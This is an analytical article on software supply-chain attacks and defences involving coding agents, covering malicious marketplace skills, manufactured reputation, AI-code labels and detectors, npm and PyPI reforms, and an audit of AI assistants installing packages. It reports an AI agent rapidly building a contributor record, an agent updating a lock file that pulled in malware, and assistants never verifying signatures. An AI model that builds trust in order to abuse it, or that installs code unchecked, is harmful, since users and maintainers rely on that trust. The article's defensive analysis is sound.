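ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, at first required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old. In February 2026, Koi disclosed a campaign it named ClawHavoc, in which ClawHub skills with names similar to popular ones installed password-stealing software. Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub vary widely. *ASTELD* (2026) gives the first two counts below, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) gives the third.

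| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender | over 10,700 | over 824 | about 8% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites an even higher early figure of about 17% from Bitdefender. The shares differ mostly because the marketplace grew. The last study examined 23 times as many skills as Koi did but found less than twice as many malicious ones. It also counted only cases its researchers had confirmed by hand.

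Three publishers published 91% of those 627 skills, and one account had 354. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, had already analysed 314 skills from that account by early February. A limit on how much a new account can publish would have stopped most of this with little effect on honest publishers. It would do much less against an operation like FakeGit, which averaged just over one repository per profile. ClawHub eventually cleaned up its registry, where only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable by 15 July.

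Removing a skill from one place doesn't remove its copies elsewhere. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found the same malicious skills reappearing under new names and authors. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that has published "improved" versions of popular skills since July. The original account is gone, but on 26 November the security company AIR Security still found the malware in 487 public repositories, 413 of them forks. The malware included a genuine, validly signed program from the text editor Notepad++ and used it to load the harmful part.

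Marketplaces have added security scans, but these can mislead as well. One of the malicious skills was still listed on the marketplace skills.sh, marked as having passed three independent audits. A user would reasonably trust three passed audits more than a star count.

Once someone has identified one copy, matching code can help find others. This is harder for agent skills because they mix prose, settings and code. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) introduces a tool that compares all three.

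### Reputation earned in order to abuse it

Some attackers publish something harmless and add malicious code later. The OpenClaw installer was clean for about two weeks after its owner's previous commit. He et al. found a repository that looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes Zenity Labs' research on attackers who did this with cloned skills. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

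The best-known case of manufactured reputation involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in late 2021. Other accounts, probably part of the same effort, complained that the project's lone maintainer was too slow, and he gradually gave Jia Tan more control. In February 2024, after more than two years of contributing, Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden back door.

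Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door about five weeks later while investigating why remote logins had become roughly half a second slower. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but hardly any stable ones. Anyone checking Jia Tan's record would have found two years of real work on the project. Comparing the release with the public source code would have been more useful, because part of the back door was only in the release archive.

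Jia Tan's approach took years of skilled work on a single target. Coding agents could do much of that work, and for several projects at once. In February 2026, Socket described a GitHub account called Kai Gritun, run by an AI agent, that had proposed about a hundred changes to open-source projects in two weeks. Some well-known projects accepted its contributions, which appeared harmless. The case shows that an agent can build a contributor's record quickly. Becoming a trusted maintainer is a much bigger step, and Jia Tan managed it at XZ Utils partly because the existing maintainer was overworked.

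### Old, widely watched projects

Reputation still works fairly well for projects that many people have used for years. An impostor trying to match the 67,000 stars of awesome-claude-skills could buy them for $6,700 at the lowest price, but would need 67,000 accounts. That is more than a fifth of all the accounts StarScout linked to fake-star campaigns in five and a half years. It is even harder to fake thousands of other projects that depend on a package. Wide use also made it likely that someone like Freund would notice when XZ Utils behaved abnormally.

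However, a project's good reputation helps users only if they find the original. Someone who lands on a copy with 63 stars may never see the original with 67,000. Age doesn't prevent takeovers either. Attackers wanted TanStack, keyv and Axios because so many people trusted these established projects.

New software has no such history to compare. Trend Micro reports that criminals set up fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories within 24 hours after Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. The same operation has imitated more than 25 software brands since February 2026. No copy of a day-old leak could have had a long record, so users had little besides the readme and the search results to judge it by.

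Hao He and colleagues suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from active users and to evidence that people use a project. This would make popularity harder to buy, though it would also favour established projects over good new ones. Postmark's simpler advice is to avoid any package that uses its name but isn't listed in its documentation. This works regardless of the package's age, provided the user reaches Postmark's real website.

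## Labels and detectors for AI-generated code

A coding agent can write a program's code, readme and commit history, so a user might want to know whether one did. An AI-code label indicates that a model wrote some code. It can be a record, such as a developer's declaration that a model helped; a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that the company running the model hides in its output; or a detector's estimate based on the style of the finished code.

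### Declarations in commits

Most declarations are short lines at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these lines are optional. Claude Code lets users replace its line with any text, Cursor lets users turn its line off, and Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its Visual Studio Code editor in three consecutive releases. A jump in labelled commits may therefore reflect a new default setting more than a change in how people work.

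A missing declaration is weak evidence that code was written without AI. *AgenTag* (2026) examined a research dataset of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. At least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human contained text disclosing the use of an agent. Horikawa and colleagues also describe a dispute over a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said AI had only autocompleted code. The commits carried no declaration, and the rest of the public record doesn't show who was right.

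Disclosure rates depend heavily on project rules and individual habits. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the 2026 pull requests of 11 quantum-computing projects and eight other scientific projects for disclosures of AI use. The median disclosure rate was 0.43% for the quantum projects and 4.56% for the others. All eight of the other projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do. In one project, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, and one maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

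Searching commits for the names of AI tools produces false positives. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that only 31% of 13,617 commits mentioning such tools clearly said that AI had written or helped with the work. Most of the others described features, such as "add Copilot support".

### Tamper-evident records of agent sessions

A one-line declaration doesn't show what the agent did. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a signed record that links an agent's session to its results and lists the model and tools the agent used. The format resembles build provenance but covers the earlier stage of writing the code.

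*EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) introduces an open-source tool that saves each prompt with the lines the agent added or removed in response. The tool then publishes a hash of each record on a blockchain, where the hash works much like an entry in a transparency log.

Outsiders can check when a record existed, which key submitted it, and whether anyone has since altered, reordered or deleted it. The record may still be false, because the person running the tool could make up the prompts and changes before submitting them. Santos acknowledges this and describes the benefit as turning undetectable tampering into detectable fabrication. That seems to overstate the benefit, since a careful fabrication would look like any other record.

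The trial was small, with 14 records on a test network and 50 artificial ones on a simulator, all made by Santos. He estimates network fees of $18 to $35 per 10,000 records. For people who only need a timestamp, he recommends Sigstore's log, which is free and more mature. Publishing session records is also a privacy risk, because prompts can contain passwords and nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

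Full session logs are tedious to read, and summaries of them may not be reliable. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that stored session logs with its commits. The AI-written summaries of those logs left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions.

### Watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing among several plausible ones. In the standard watermarking scheme, software uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into a green list and a red list, then makes the model more likely to choose green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find too many to be a coincidence.

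Watermarking works only where the model can choose between several acceptable tokens. In prose, "big" and "large" are often interchangeable, but in code the next token may have to be a closing bracket or the exact name of a library function, because anything else would break the program. The watermark can't change those tokens, so a page of code has fewer places to hide a signal than a page of prose.

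*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) marks code through the names in it, which programmers are free to choose. The software instructs the model to prefer variable names, function names and comments that start with certain "green" letters. A secret key selects these letters from the ones programmers use most, which keeps the names fairly natural. If the program fails its tests or has too few green letters, the software prompts the model again. Getting an acceptable program usually takes about two attempts.

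The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models. To detect the watermark, the software counts the initial letters of the N names and comments in a program. Suppose I of them are green, and that a share γ would be green in ordinary human code. For small programs, the probability of getting at least I green letters by chance is

p = Σ C(N, i) γ^i (1 − γ)^(N−i), summed from i = I to N,

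where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. In PromptMark, γ is between about 0.52 and 0.62. If it is 0.55 and 18 of 20 names are green, p is about 0.1%, which is strong evidence of a watermark. If a program has only five names and all five are green, p is still 5%. A very short program can't provide strong evidence, however well the model follows its instructions.

Fahad and colleagues tested two models on two standard sets of short Python problems. The table shows the share of watermarked programs that their final method detected when they allowed it to flag 1% or 5% of unmarked programs by mistake.

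| Model and problem set | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MBPP | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HumanEval | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, MBPP | 87% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 64% | 71% |

HumanEval is harder for the detector because its solutions contain fewer names and comments. Both sets consist of small exercises, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a real application, where many names have to match existing code.

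The watermarked programs solved between 89% and 97% of the problems. On MBPP, they solved about 30 percentage points more than programs without a watermark. This is probably because PromptMark reports which tests failed and lets the model try again, since watermarking almost certainly doesn't make models better programmers. The results therefore can't show whether the watermark itself does any harm.

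Editing a marked program can make the mark harder to detect. Fahad and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.95 when they deleted the comments and to 0.71 when another model reworded the programs. Changing only the layout should have no effect, because the detector uses only names and comments.

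A watermark is good evidence that code came from a particular service, but its absence means very little because the operator may never have added one, or later edits may have removed it.

### Detectors

A detector needs no cooperation from the developer or the AI company. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, started with a small code model and made two versions of it, training one on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. For each token x_t in a new file, the detector computes

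s_t = log p_AI(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_human(x_t | earlier tokens).

A token's score is positive if the AI-trained version gave the token a higher probability than the human-trained one did. In the simplest form of the detector, a file's score is the average over its tokens. The subtraction is needed because some code is predictable whoever writes it. Using only the AI-trained version's probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, compared with 0.84 for the difference.

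The researchers tested the detector on 11,773 files containing AI code and 2,541 human files. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the human files, the best version caught 48% of the files with AI code. It did well on files that a model had written entirely. When a model had only filled gaps in human code, the detector did little better than calling every file human.

The file-level false-positive rate stayed low on older code. Of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%, depending on the version. It did much worse on parts of a file, wrongly flagging 9.9% of eight-line blocks and 17.3% of single lines. A tool that highlighted suspected AI lines would therefore mark about one human-written line in six. The rate also varied by programming language, reaching about ten times the overall rate in the worst case.

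Ordinary reformatting has a limited effect on detection. When Xu and colleagues standardised all the formatting, their detector's AUROC fell by only 3.5 points out of 100, although *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), another detection study, does use layout. Comments matter far more. Ignoring them cut the share of AI files caught by the detector's simplest version from 47% to 21%.

Detectors also depend on training with similar code. On a collection of code from other models and prompts, the best version caught 14.5% of AI files at the same 1% false-positive setting. After training on that collection, it caught 94%. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test with two million samples from 77 models, likewise found that detectors perform poorly on code from unfamiliar languages and models, and especially poorly on code that mixes human and AI work.

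AI-written commits are even harder to detect. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits and removed any declarations of AI authorship before testing several detectors. In the main test, 5.9% of the commits had declared an agent as author. Out of 1,000 commits with the same share of agent work, the most precise detector would flag about 88, 29 by agents and 59 by people. Some of those 59 may be undeclared AI work, because the researchers counted a commit as human if they found no declaration. The detector may therefore be somewhat better than these figures suggest, but it would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone.

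Most of the signal distinguishing AI commits from human ones came from the commit messages. In a typical repository, the median message had 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for a human. When detectors used only the code changes, the best AUROC was 0.72, and it fell to 0.53 for Claude Code when the researchers compared commits of similar size. Someone who installs a package gets the code without the commit messages, so a detector would have to rely on the code, which is weaker evidence.

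The accuracy of an unchanged detector can also vary over time. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025. Its AUROC for Copilot was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a change in the standard text in Copilot's messages. Human developers have also started writing longer messages, which makes them look more like agents.

### What a label would tell a user

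Suppose a label always showed correctly whether a package contained AI-written code. Assume, for illustration, that 90% of malicious packages and 80% of harmless ones contain some, and that 1% of all packages are malicious.

Out of 10,000 packages, 100 are malicious, and 90 of those contain AI code. Of the 9,900 harmless packages, 7,920 contain it. In total, 8,010 packages contain AI code, and 90 of them are malicious. Learning that a package contains AI code therefore raises the probability that it is malicious from 1% to about 1.1%.

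Even if every malicious package contained AI code, the probability that a labeled package is malicious would rise only to 1.25%. The label is weak evidence of malice because AI code is also common in harmless packages, and it becomes weaker as AI use grows among honest developers. For the label to raise the probability to 10%, malicious packages would have to be 11 times as likely as harmless ones to contain AI code.

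Learning that a package contains no AI code would be more useful. Only 10 of the 1,990 packages without AI code are malicious, so the chance that the package is malicious would halve to 0.5%. But none of the three kinds of label can prove that no model was involved. If a detector catches 48% of packages with AI code and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, an unflagged package still has a 0.92% chance of being malicious. Impostors could also leave out a declaration, and would have a reason to if users trusted unlabelled packages more.

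A label also doesn't help someone tell a clone from the original, because honest and dishonest developers use the same tools.

### Licensing, review and faulty models

Labels are more useful to the people who maintain a program, for example in licensing. Under US Copyright Office guidance quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026), from the personal blog LPAR, people can claim copyright in their own contributions to a partly AI-generated work and should identify them. That is hard to do years later without records. *Corporate Linux* also argues that unlabelled AI code would make the Linux kernel's licence unenforceable in the US. This seems exaggerated, because much of the kernel is older than any coding model, and LPAR concedes that the law is unsettled.

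Labels also help reviewers decide how closely to read a change. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that this was the main reason projects gave for requesting labels. It helps reviewers to know how the contributor used the model. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, suggested a note such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which shows that the same model may have written both the code and the tests meant to catch its mistakes.

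A third use of labels is tracing code from a faulty model. If a particular version often produces insecure password checks or repeatedly outputs the same nonexistent package name, maintainers could search for every commit labelled with that version. The label must give the exact version, because a search for "AI-assisted" might match half the project. PromptMark could also help if each model had its own key. Unlabelled code would still need a separate search, so a short list of matches wouldn't show that the rest of the program was safe.

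### Disclosure rules and named responsibility

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tried both main approaches to AI-written contributions. In November 2025 the developer Jeff Layton said that Claude Code had written the first version of a patch and that he wasn't sure how to credit the tool. *LLM disclosure* (Corbet, 2025) quotes Neil Brown's reply that people who fully understand a change and can defend it needn't credit their tools.

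It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the kernel's maintainers agreed in late 2025 to insist on human accountability and to ask for disclosure of AI use. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* then instructed contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

In July 2026, Layton proposed dropping the line. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the lines gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. In an exchange that Layton (2026) quotes on the kernel mailing list, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the project could get more people to comply, that contributors could make up a name for the model, and that he wanted the line as a signal when reviewing patches. He said it was already useful for many of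 the patches he received.

Christian Brauner suggested shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". This would have ended the advertising and still let reviewers see that an LLM was used, but it would have removed the model version needed to trace a faulty model. When Corbet (2026) circulated the change, he noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches. Brauner (2026) had also proposed letting each part of the kernel set its own rule.

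In October, the Linux kernel maintainers dropped their requirement that contributors tag AI-generated code (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). They still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to a news report quoted by LPAR, though Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) makes the change sound like indifference. The maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, a note that accompanies a set of patches, instead of the permanent changelog. That suits reviewers, who read the letter when the patch arrives, but is much less useful to someone tracing a faulty model or checking a licence years later.

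The Linux kernel still holds contributors responsible for the code they submit. They add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit it. The current documentation forbids AI agents from adding that line and requires the person submitting the patch to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

Holding a person responsible removes the need to work out which tool wrote what, and it also prevents a conflict of interest. *Bridging the Gap* describes scientific software whose quality rules require someone other than the author to verify each change. If the AI counted as the author, the person who directed it could approve their own work, so the project treats that person as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote.

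The case for mandatory disclosure is that honest contributors can disclose AI use in one line, and nobody can reliably detect it later. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that maintainers who need this information require a declaration and use software to check that each commit includes one. That check can catch a forgotten declaration but not a false one.

Several projects ask contributors to disclose AI-generated code. Picoclaw requires every pull request to say whether its code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, asks people who submit pull requests through an AI agent to say so in the title, and offers faster processing in return. This incentive for honesty is sensible because detectors are too weak to reliably identify AI-generated code that contributors don't disclose.

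Projects can both label AI-generated code and hold contributors responsible for it. Picoclaw, for example, requires contributors to review and validate even the code they label "fully AI-generated". For security, responsibility probably matters more, because it also covers code that nobody labelled. But it works only if the contributor's name belongs to someone with something to lose. XZ Utils received two years of contributions under the name Jia Tan, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

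## What is checked at the moment of installation

A programmer who installs a finished package rarely knows who took responsibility for the code. The package manager does any checking that happens during installation. npm's checks are stronger than they were a year ago, but the default checks still don't show who made the file.

### npm's defaults

| | What npm does by default | What the programmer can add |
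|---|---|---|
| File hash | Compares each download with the recorded hash | Nothing needed |
| Lock file | Installs the recorded versions if they still fit the project's ranges | A stricter command that refuses to change the lock file |
| Registry signature and provenance | Doesn't verify them | A separate command that verifies both |
| Install scripts | Blocks those of dependencies, since version 12 | A list of packages that may run them |
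| Age of the release | Ignores it | A minimum age, since February 2026 |

A lock file keeps out malicious new releases and altered copies of old ones, but only until someone updates it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that updated the lock file of a company's experimental project while a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package the project depended on, was available. The malware ran, and the company found it only because of an unusual load on the system.

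npm's audit command compares a project's dependencies with a database of known problems. Aleinikov (2026), in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works*, points out that nobody has yet reported a malicious version published twenty minutes ago, so the audit comes back clean.

### Blocking install scripts

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 got into npm through maintainers' accounts and added scripts that ran during installation to steal credentials. GitHub removed more than 500 packages. npm 12, released in July 2026, would have blocked those scripts. GitHub says that, by default, the release also blocks dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry.

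Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks, says almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time. GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* calls disabling install scripts the most effective defence.

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code elsewhere in a package from running when a program loads it, which may be minutes later. It wouldn't have stopped the September 2025 attack on chalk and debug, two very popular npm packages, in which malware changed cryptocurrency addresses inside web applications. It also wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which copied emails as it sent them.

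Some legitimate packages also need a script to compile part of their code. The programmer can approve these scripts one by one, and npm saves the approvals with the project. A programmer with a long list of pending approvals may well accept them all.

### Other reforms at npm, GitHub and PyPI

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes between March and July altered defaults instead of adding options. The table includes some of the changes GitHub lists and one made by PyPI.

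| Change | What it would stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Less trusted workflows can no longer alter the shared cache (June) | The route into TanStack's release build | Malicious source code, as in ChainDrop |
| Important npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email or use of a recovery code (June) | An intruder who takes over an account this way and publishes at once | Stolen publishing tokens |
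| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, waits three days before proposing a new version (July) | Short-lived attacks such as the one on chalk and debug | Attacks that stay hidden longer |
| PyPI refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old (July) | Malware added to an old, trusted version | New malicious versions |

npm is also restricting tokens that let automated systems skip the second login factor. From about January 2027, a thief with one of these tokens will be able to submit a release, but a maintainer will have to approve it. This should make worms that spread through stolen tokens much slower.

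PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. A Python release can contain several files, for example for different versions of Python, and publishers used to be able to add more at any time. Someone with stolen credentials could therefore have added malware to a version that people had trusted for years, though nobody is known to have tried this. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the compromise of LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx, in March revived the idea of a time limit. The rule wouldn't have stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were new releases.

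The rule has little effect on honest publishers. Of the 15,000 most popular projects, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

### Waiting before installing a new version

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an update tool or package manager ignore any version younger than a set age. With a seven-day wait, the tool picks the newest version that has been public for at least a week. Dependabot waits three days by default, except for security updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

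Waiting works if someone discovers the malware before the wait ends. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the figures for chalk and debug, and Datadog Security Labs gives those for Axios and s1ngularity, another npm attack.

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug | About two hours | Yes |
| Axios | About three hours | Yes |
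| s1ngularity | About four hours | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | About a week | No |
| XZ Utils | About five weeks | No |

William Woodruff, who popularised the idea of waiting before installing a new release in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and says a wait could have filtered out most of them. But both reviews cover well-known attacks, mostly on popular packages that many people watch. An obscure clone may stay up for much longer. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* says that thousands of malicious packages remain on npm even though credible researchers have reported them.

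The waiting period also does not verify who published a package. An impostor's clone passes the check if it stays up for a week, so the wait protects better against a hijacked original than against a copycat who is willing to wait.

Few projects used Dependabot's waiting period while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that only 135 (9%) adopted the wait in its first ten months. Most settings that included a general delay used seven days. Dependabot now waits by default, so the wait covers many more projects, but it is shorter than most early adopters chose.

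Dependabot's wait doesn't apply when a programmer or an AI agent installs something directly, so the package manager needs its own setting to impose one. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, found such settings in npm, its main competitors and the three major Python installers. The settings had at least fourteen different names across all the tools he surveyed. A setting in one project's files may not protect a programmer who installs something outside that project.

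### Whether someone else has to look first

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If a release contains malware, someone less careful installs it first, and the careful users benefit from the discovery. If everyone waited, the attack might just be discovered later.

In *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, Brockmeier (2026) reports Woodruff's reply that security companies have a financial incentive to find malware as quickly as possible. They can download and examine a new version without using it in a real product, so nobody has to be harmed for the malware to be found.

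I think Woodruff is mostly right about malware that a scanner can recognise. Koi's software, for example, flagged postmark-mcp without needing a customer complaint. But Andres Freund found the XZ Utils back door because he was running the affected version and it was slow. If everyone had waited five weeks to install that version, he might have found it five weeks later. Waiting therefore depends on other users mainly to detect well-hidden attacks, which are also the attacks it is least likely to stop.

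Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new version for a few days before releasing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the version during that time, and maintainers would get notice of releases they hadn't made. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds most packages for two to ten days before moving them from its unstable branch to its testing branch. A registry-wide delay would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods. Woodruff agrees that this delay would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it.

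Either kind of delay has to make exceptions for security fixes. One reader of Brockmeier's article pointed out that language models can quickly work out which flaw a fix repairs and how to exploit it, but also that if maintainers can make an update skip the wait, a malicious maintainer can too. Dependabot relies on published advisories instead of the maintainer's word to identify security updates, which is harder to abuse but depends on the advisories being accurate.

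### An audit of AI coding assistants

In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Pengyin Shan of the University of Illinois tested whether AI assistants look at signatures and similar evidence before installing software. Shan registered the hypothesis, sample and analysis before running any trials, so the results couldn't influence which outcomes counted.

Shan chose six research programs, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing, and made nine copies of each. One copy was unchanged. Four each contained one addition, either a signed release, a build attestation, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels. One contained all four additions, two had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, and one had contradictory project information.

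In each trial, an assistant received one copy and a request to install it. In half the trials, each command needed approval, which a script always gave. Logs recorded which files the assistant opened and which commands it ran, so the results didn't depend on the assistant's account of what it did.

The main study had 1,920 trials with the first three models below. Shan also tried three other models on a smaller set.

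| Model | Trials | Opened a trust file before installing or stopping | Ran a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 1 | 0 |

Assistants opened a trust file in only 9 of the 1,920 main trials, or 0.5%. They never verified one, so a forged signature worked as well as a genuine one. The approval step didn't help either, since three of the nine cases were in trials that required approval and six were in trials that didn't.

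The 0.5% figure depends heavily on Qwen, a small model that accounted for 63% of the trials and typically finished in two steps. Sonnet's rate was 2.5%. The result that no model verified anything is more robust because it held for all six models.

The assistants also worked in an unusual setting, installing from a local folder with no internet access. They ran 1,779 installation commands, and 1,214 failed, mostly because the software needed packages they couldn't download. Shan used one fixed prompt for each way of running the assistant, so the results don't show what assistants would do if told to verify. All nine cases came from two of the six programs. In practice, assistants might check more often when they can consult a public log, but this study gives little reason to expect it.

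Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification. This makes sense because software can easily run the same check every time, and the check would also help people who install packages by hand. It would still need the expected publisher's identity, and malware can have a valid record, as the TanStack attack showed.

### Human developers and invented version numbers

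The evidence on human developers is less direct. Tschacher's lookalike packages ran on more than 17,000 machines, which means many people installed software without checking its name. In Tanaka and colleagues' study, 75 projects adopted a waiting period purely for security, and 43 of them did so after warnings from an automated checking tool. People may therefore be more likely to act on a security concern when a tool raises it.

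IT Pro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who says developers accept 39% of AI-generated code without revision. They may have read that code and found nothing to change, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. The same article cites Sonatype's count of 42 million downloads in 2025 of software versions affected by Log4Shell, a security flaw for which a fix had been available for years. Automated systems probably made many of those downloads. Neither figure shows whether people would have done better than the assistants in Shan's test, but most programmers probably wouldn't have verified the signatures either.

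Sonatype also found that when GPT-5 chose components for business applications, 27.8% of the versions it recommended didn't exist. Sonatype sells tools that supply current package data, so it has an interest in this result, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) attributes such mistakes to models' reliance on old training data instead of current information. An assistant that looks up the available versions should make far fewer of these mistakes.

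An invented version number is usually less dangerous than an invented package name. If the version doesn't exist, the installation fails, and a stranger can't publish that version without access to the real package. Sonatype's more worrying finding is that GPT-5 sometimes recommended packages that were malware.

### Malware scanning before release

In April 2026, GitHub said that npm already scanned every package version for malware and that a person confirmed each detection before the registry acted. Since July, npm has scanned packages before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm releases the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

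On 7 September, four packages got onto npm carrying a worm that the security company Aikido had seen in May. Corgea (2026), another security company, reports that the main malicious file had the same hash as the one from May. That should have been one of the easiest things for a scanner to detect, and OpenSourceMalware had predicted that npm would catch attackers who reused the worm's code unchanged.

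npm replaced the four packages with placeholders about four hours and 25 minutes after publication. GitHub published its advisories a minute later, so npm's audit command would have had no advisory to report for the whole time the packages were available. A three-day wait would have protected anyone who used one, and npm 12 would have blocked the worm's install script.

This failure doesn't show how accurate the scanner is overall, because GitHub hasn't published how many malicious packages it catches or how many harmless ones it flags. GitHub also hasn't said whether the scanner uses fixed rules, a language model or something else. A language model could in principle detect that a package's code doesn't match its description, which a list of known malware can't do. But no scanner can find malware that isn't in the file yet. A scanner may also pass a clone that has harmless code but a deceptive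 name.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 0.5% of new packages are malicious, and a scanner catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 packages, 50 are malicious, and the scanner catches an average of 49.5 of them. It also flags an average of 99.5 of the 9,950 harmless packages, so only about a third of its 149 alerts are correct.

In general, if b is the share of packages that are malicious, c is the share of those that the scanner catches and f is the share of harmless packages that it flags, the probability that an alert is right is

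bc / [bc + (1 − b)f].

| Change to the example | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Scanner catches every malicious package | 33% |
| Scanner wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 83% |
| Half of all packages are malicious | 99% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alerts that are right, while catching the last 1% of malware barely changes it. The last row shows why laboratory results can mislead. If researchers test a scanner on equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, 99% of its alerts may be right, but in this registry two out of three of the same scanner's alerts would be wrong. The same applies when the scanner is a language model.

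Requiring two scanners to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. In the example, their joint alerts would include only 0.01% of harmless packages, and 98% of those alerts would be correct. In practice, different scanners tend to wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless packages, so the improvement would be smaller.

### More packages for the same reviewers

GitHub said in April that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious. If 0.5% of those packages were malicious, the scanner would raise about 447 alerts a day at the example's error rates, 298 of them false. Reviewing all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 75 hours, a day's work for nine or ten people.

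Suppose AI helps honest programmers publish so much that the total doubles to 60,000 while the number of malicious packages stays the same. The reviewers would get about 747 alerts a day, and only a fifth would be right. They would need about 125 hours to handle each day's alerts. With so many false alerts, they may also start dismissing them too quickly.

The registry could avoid much of this work by letting the scanner block packages by itself. OpenSourceMalware argues that GitHub must have done so, because people can't review hundreds of packages within five minutes. But most packages could pass in five minutes while the suspicious ones wait longer for a person, which is what GitHub's description suggests. The scanner may still block some packages by itself, since GitHub says npm blocks some but doesn't say whether a person always confirms the decision first.

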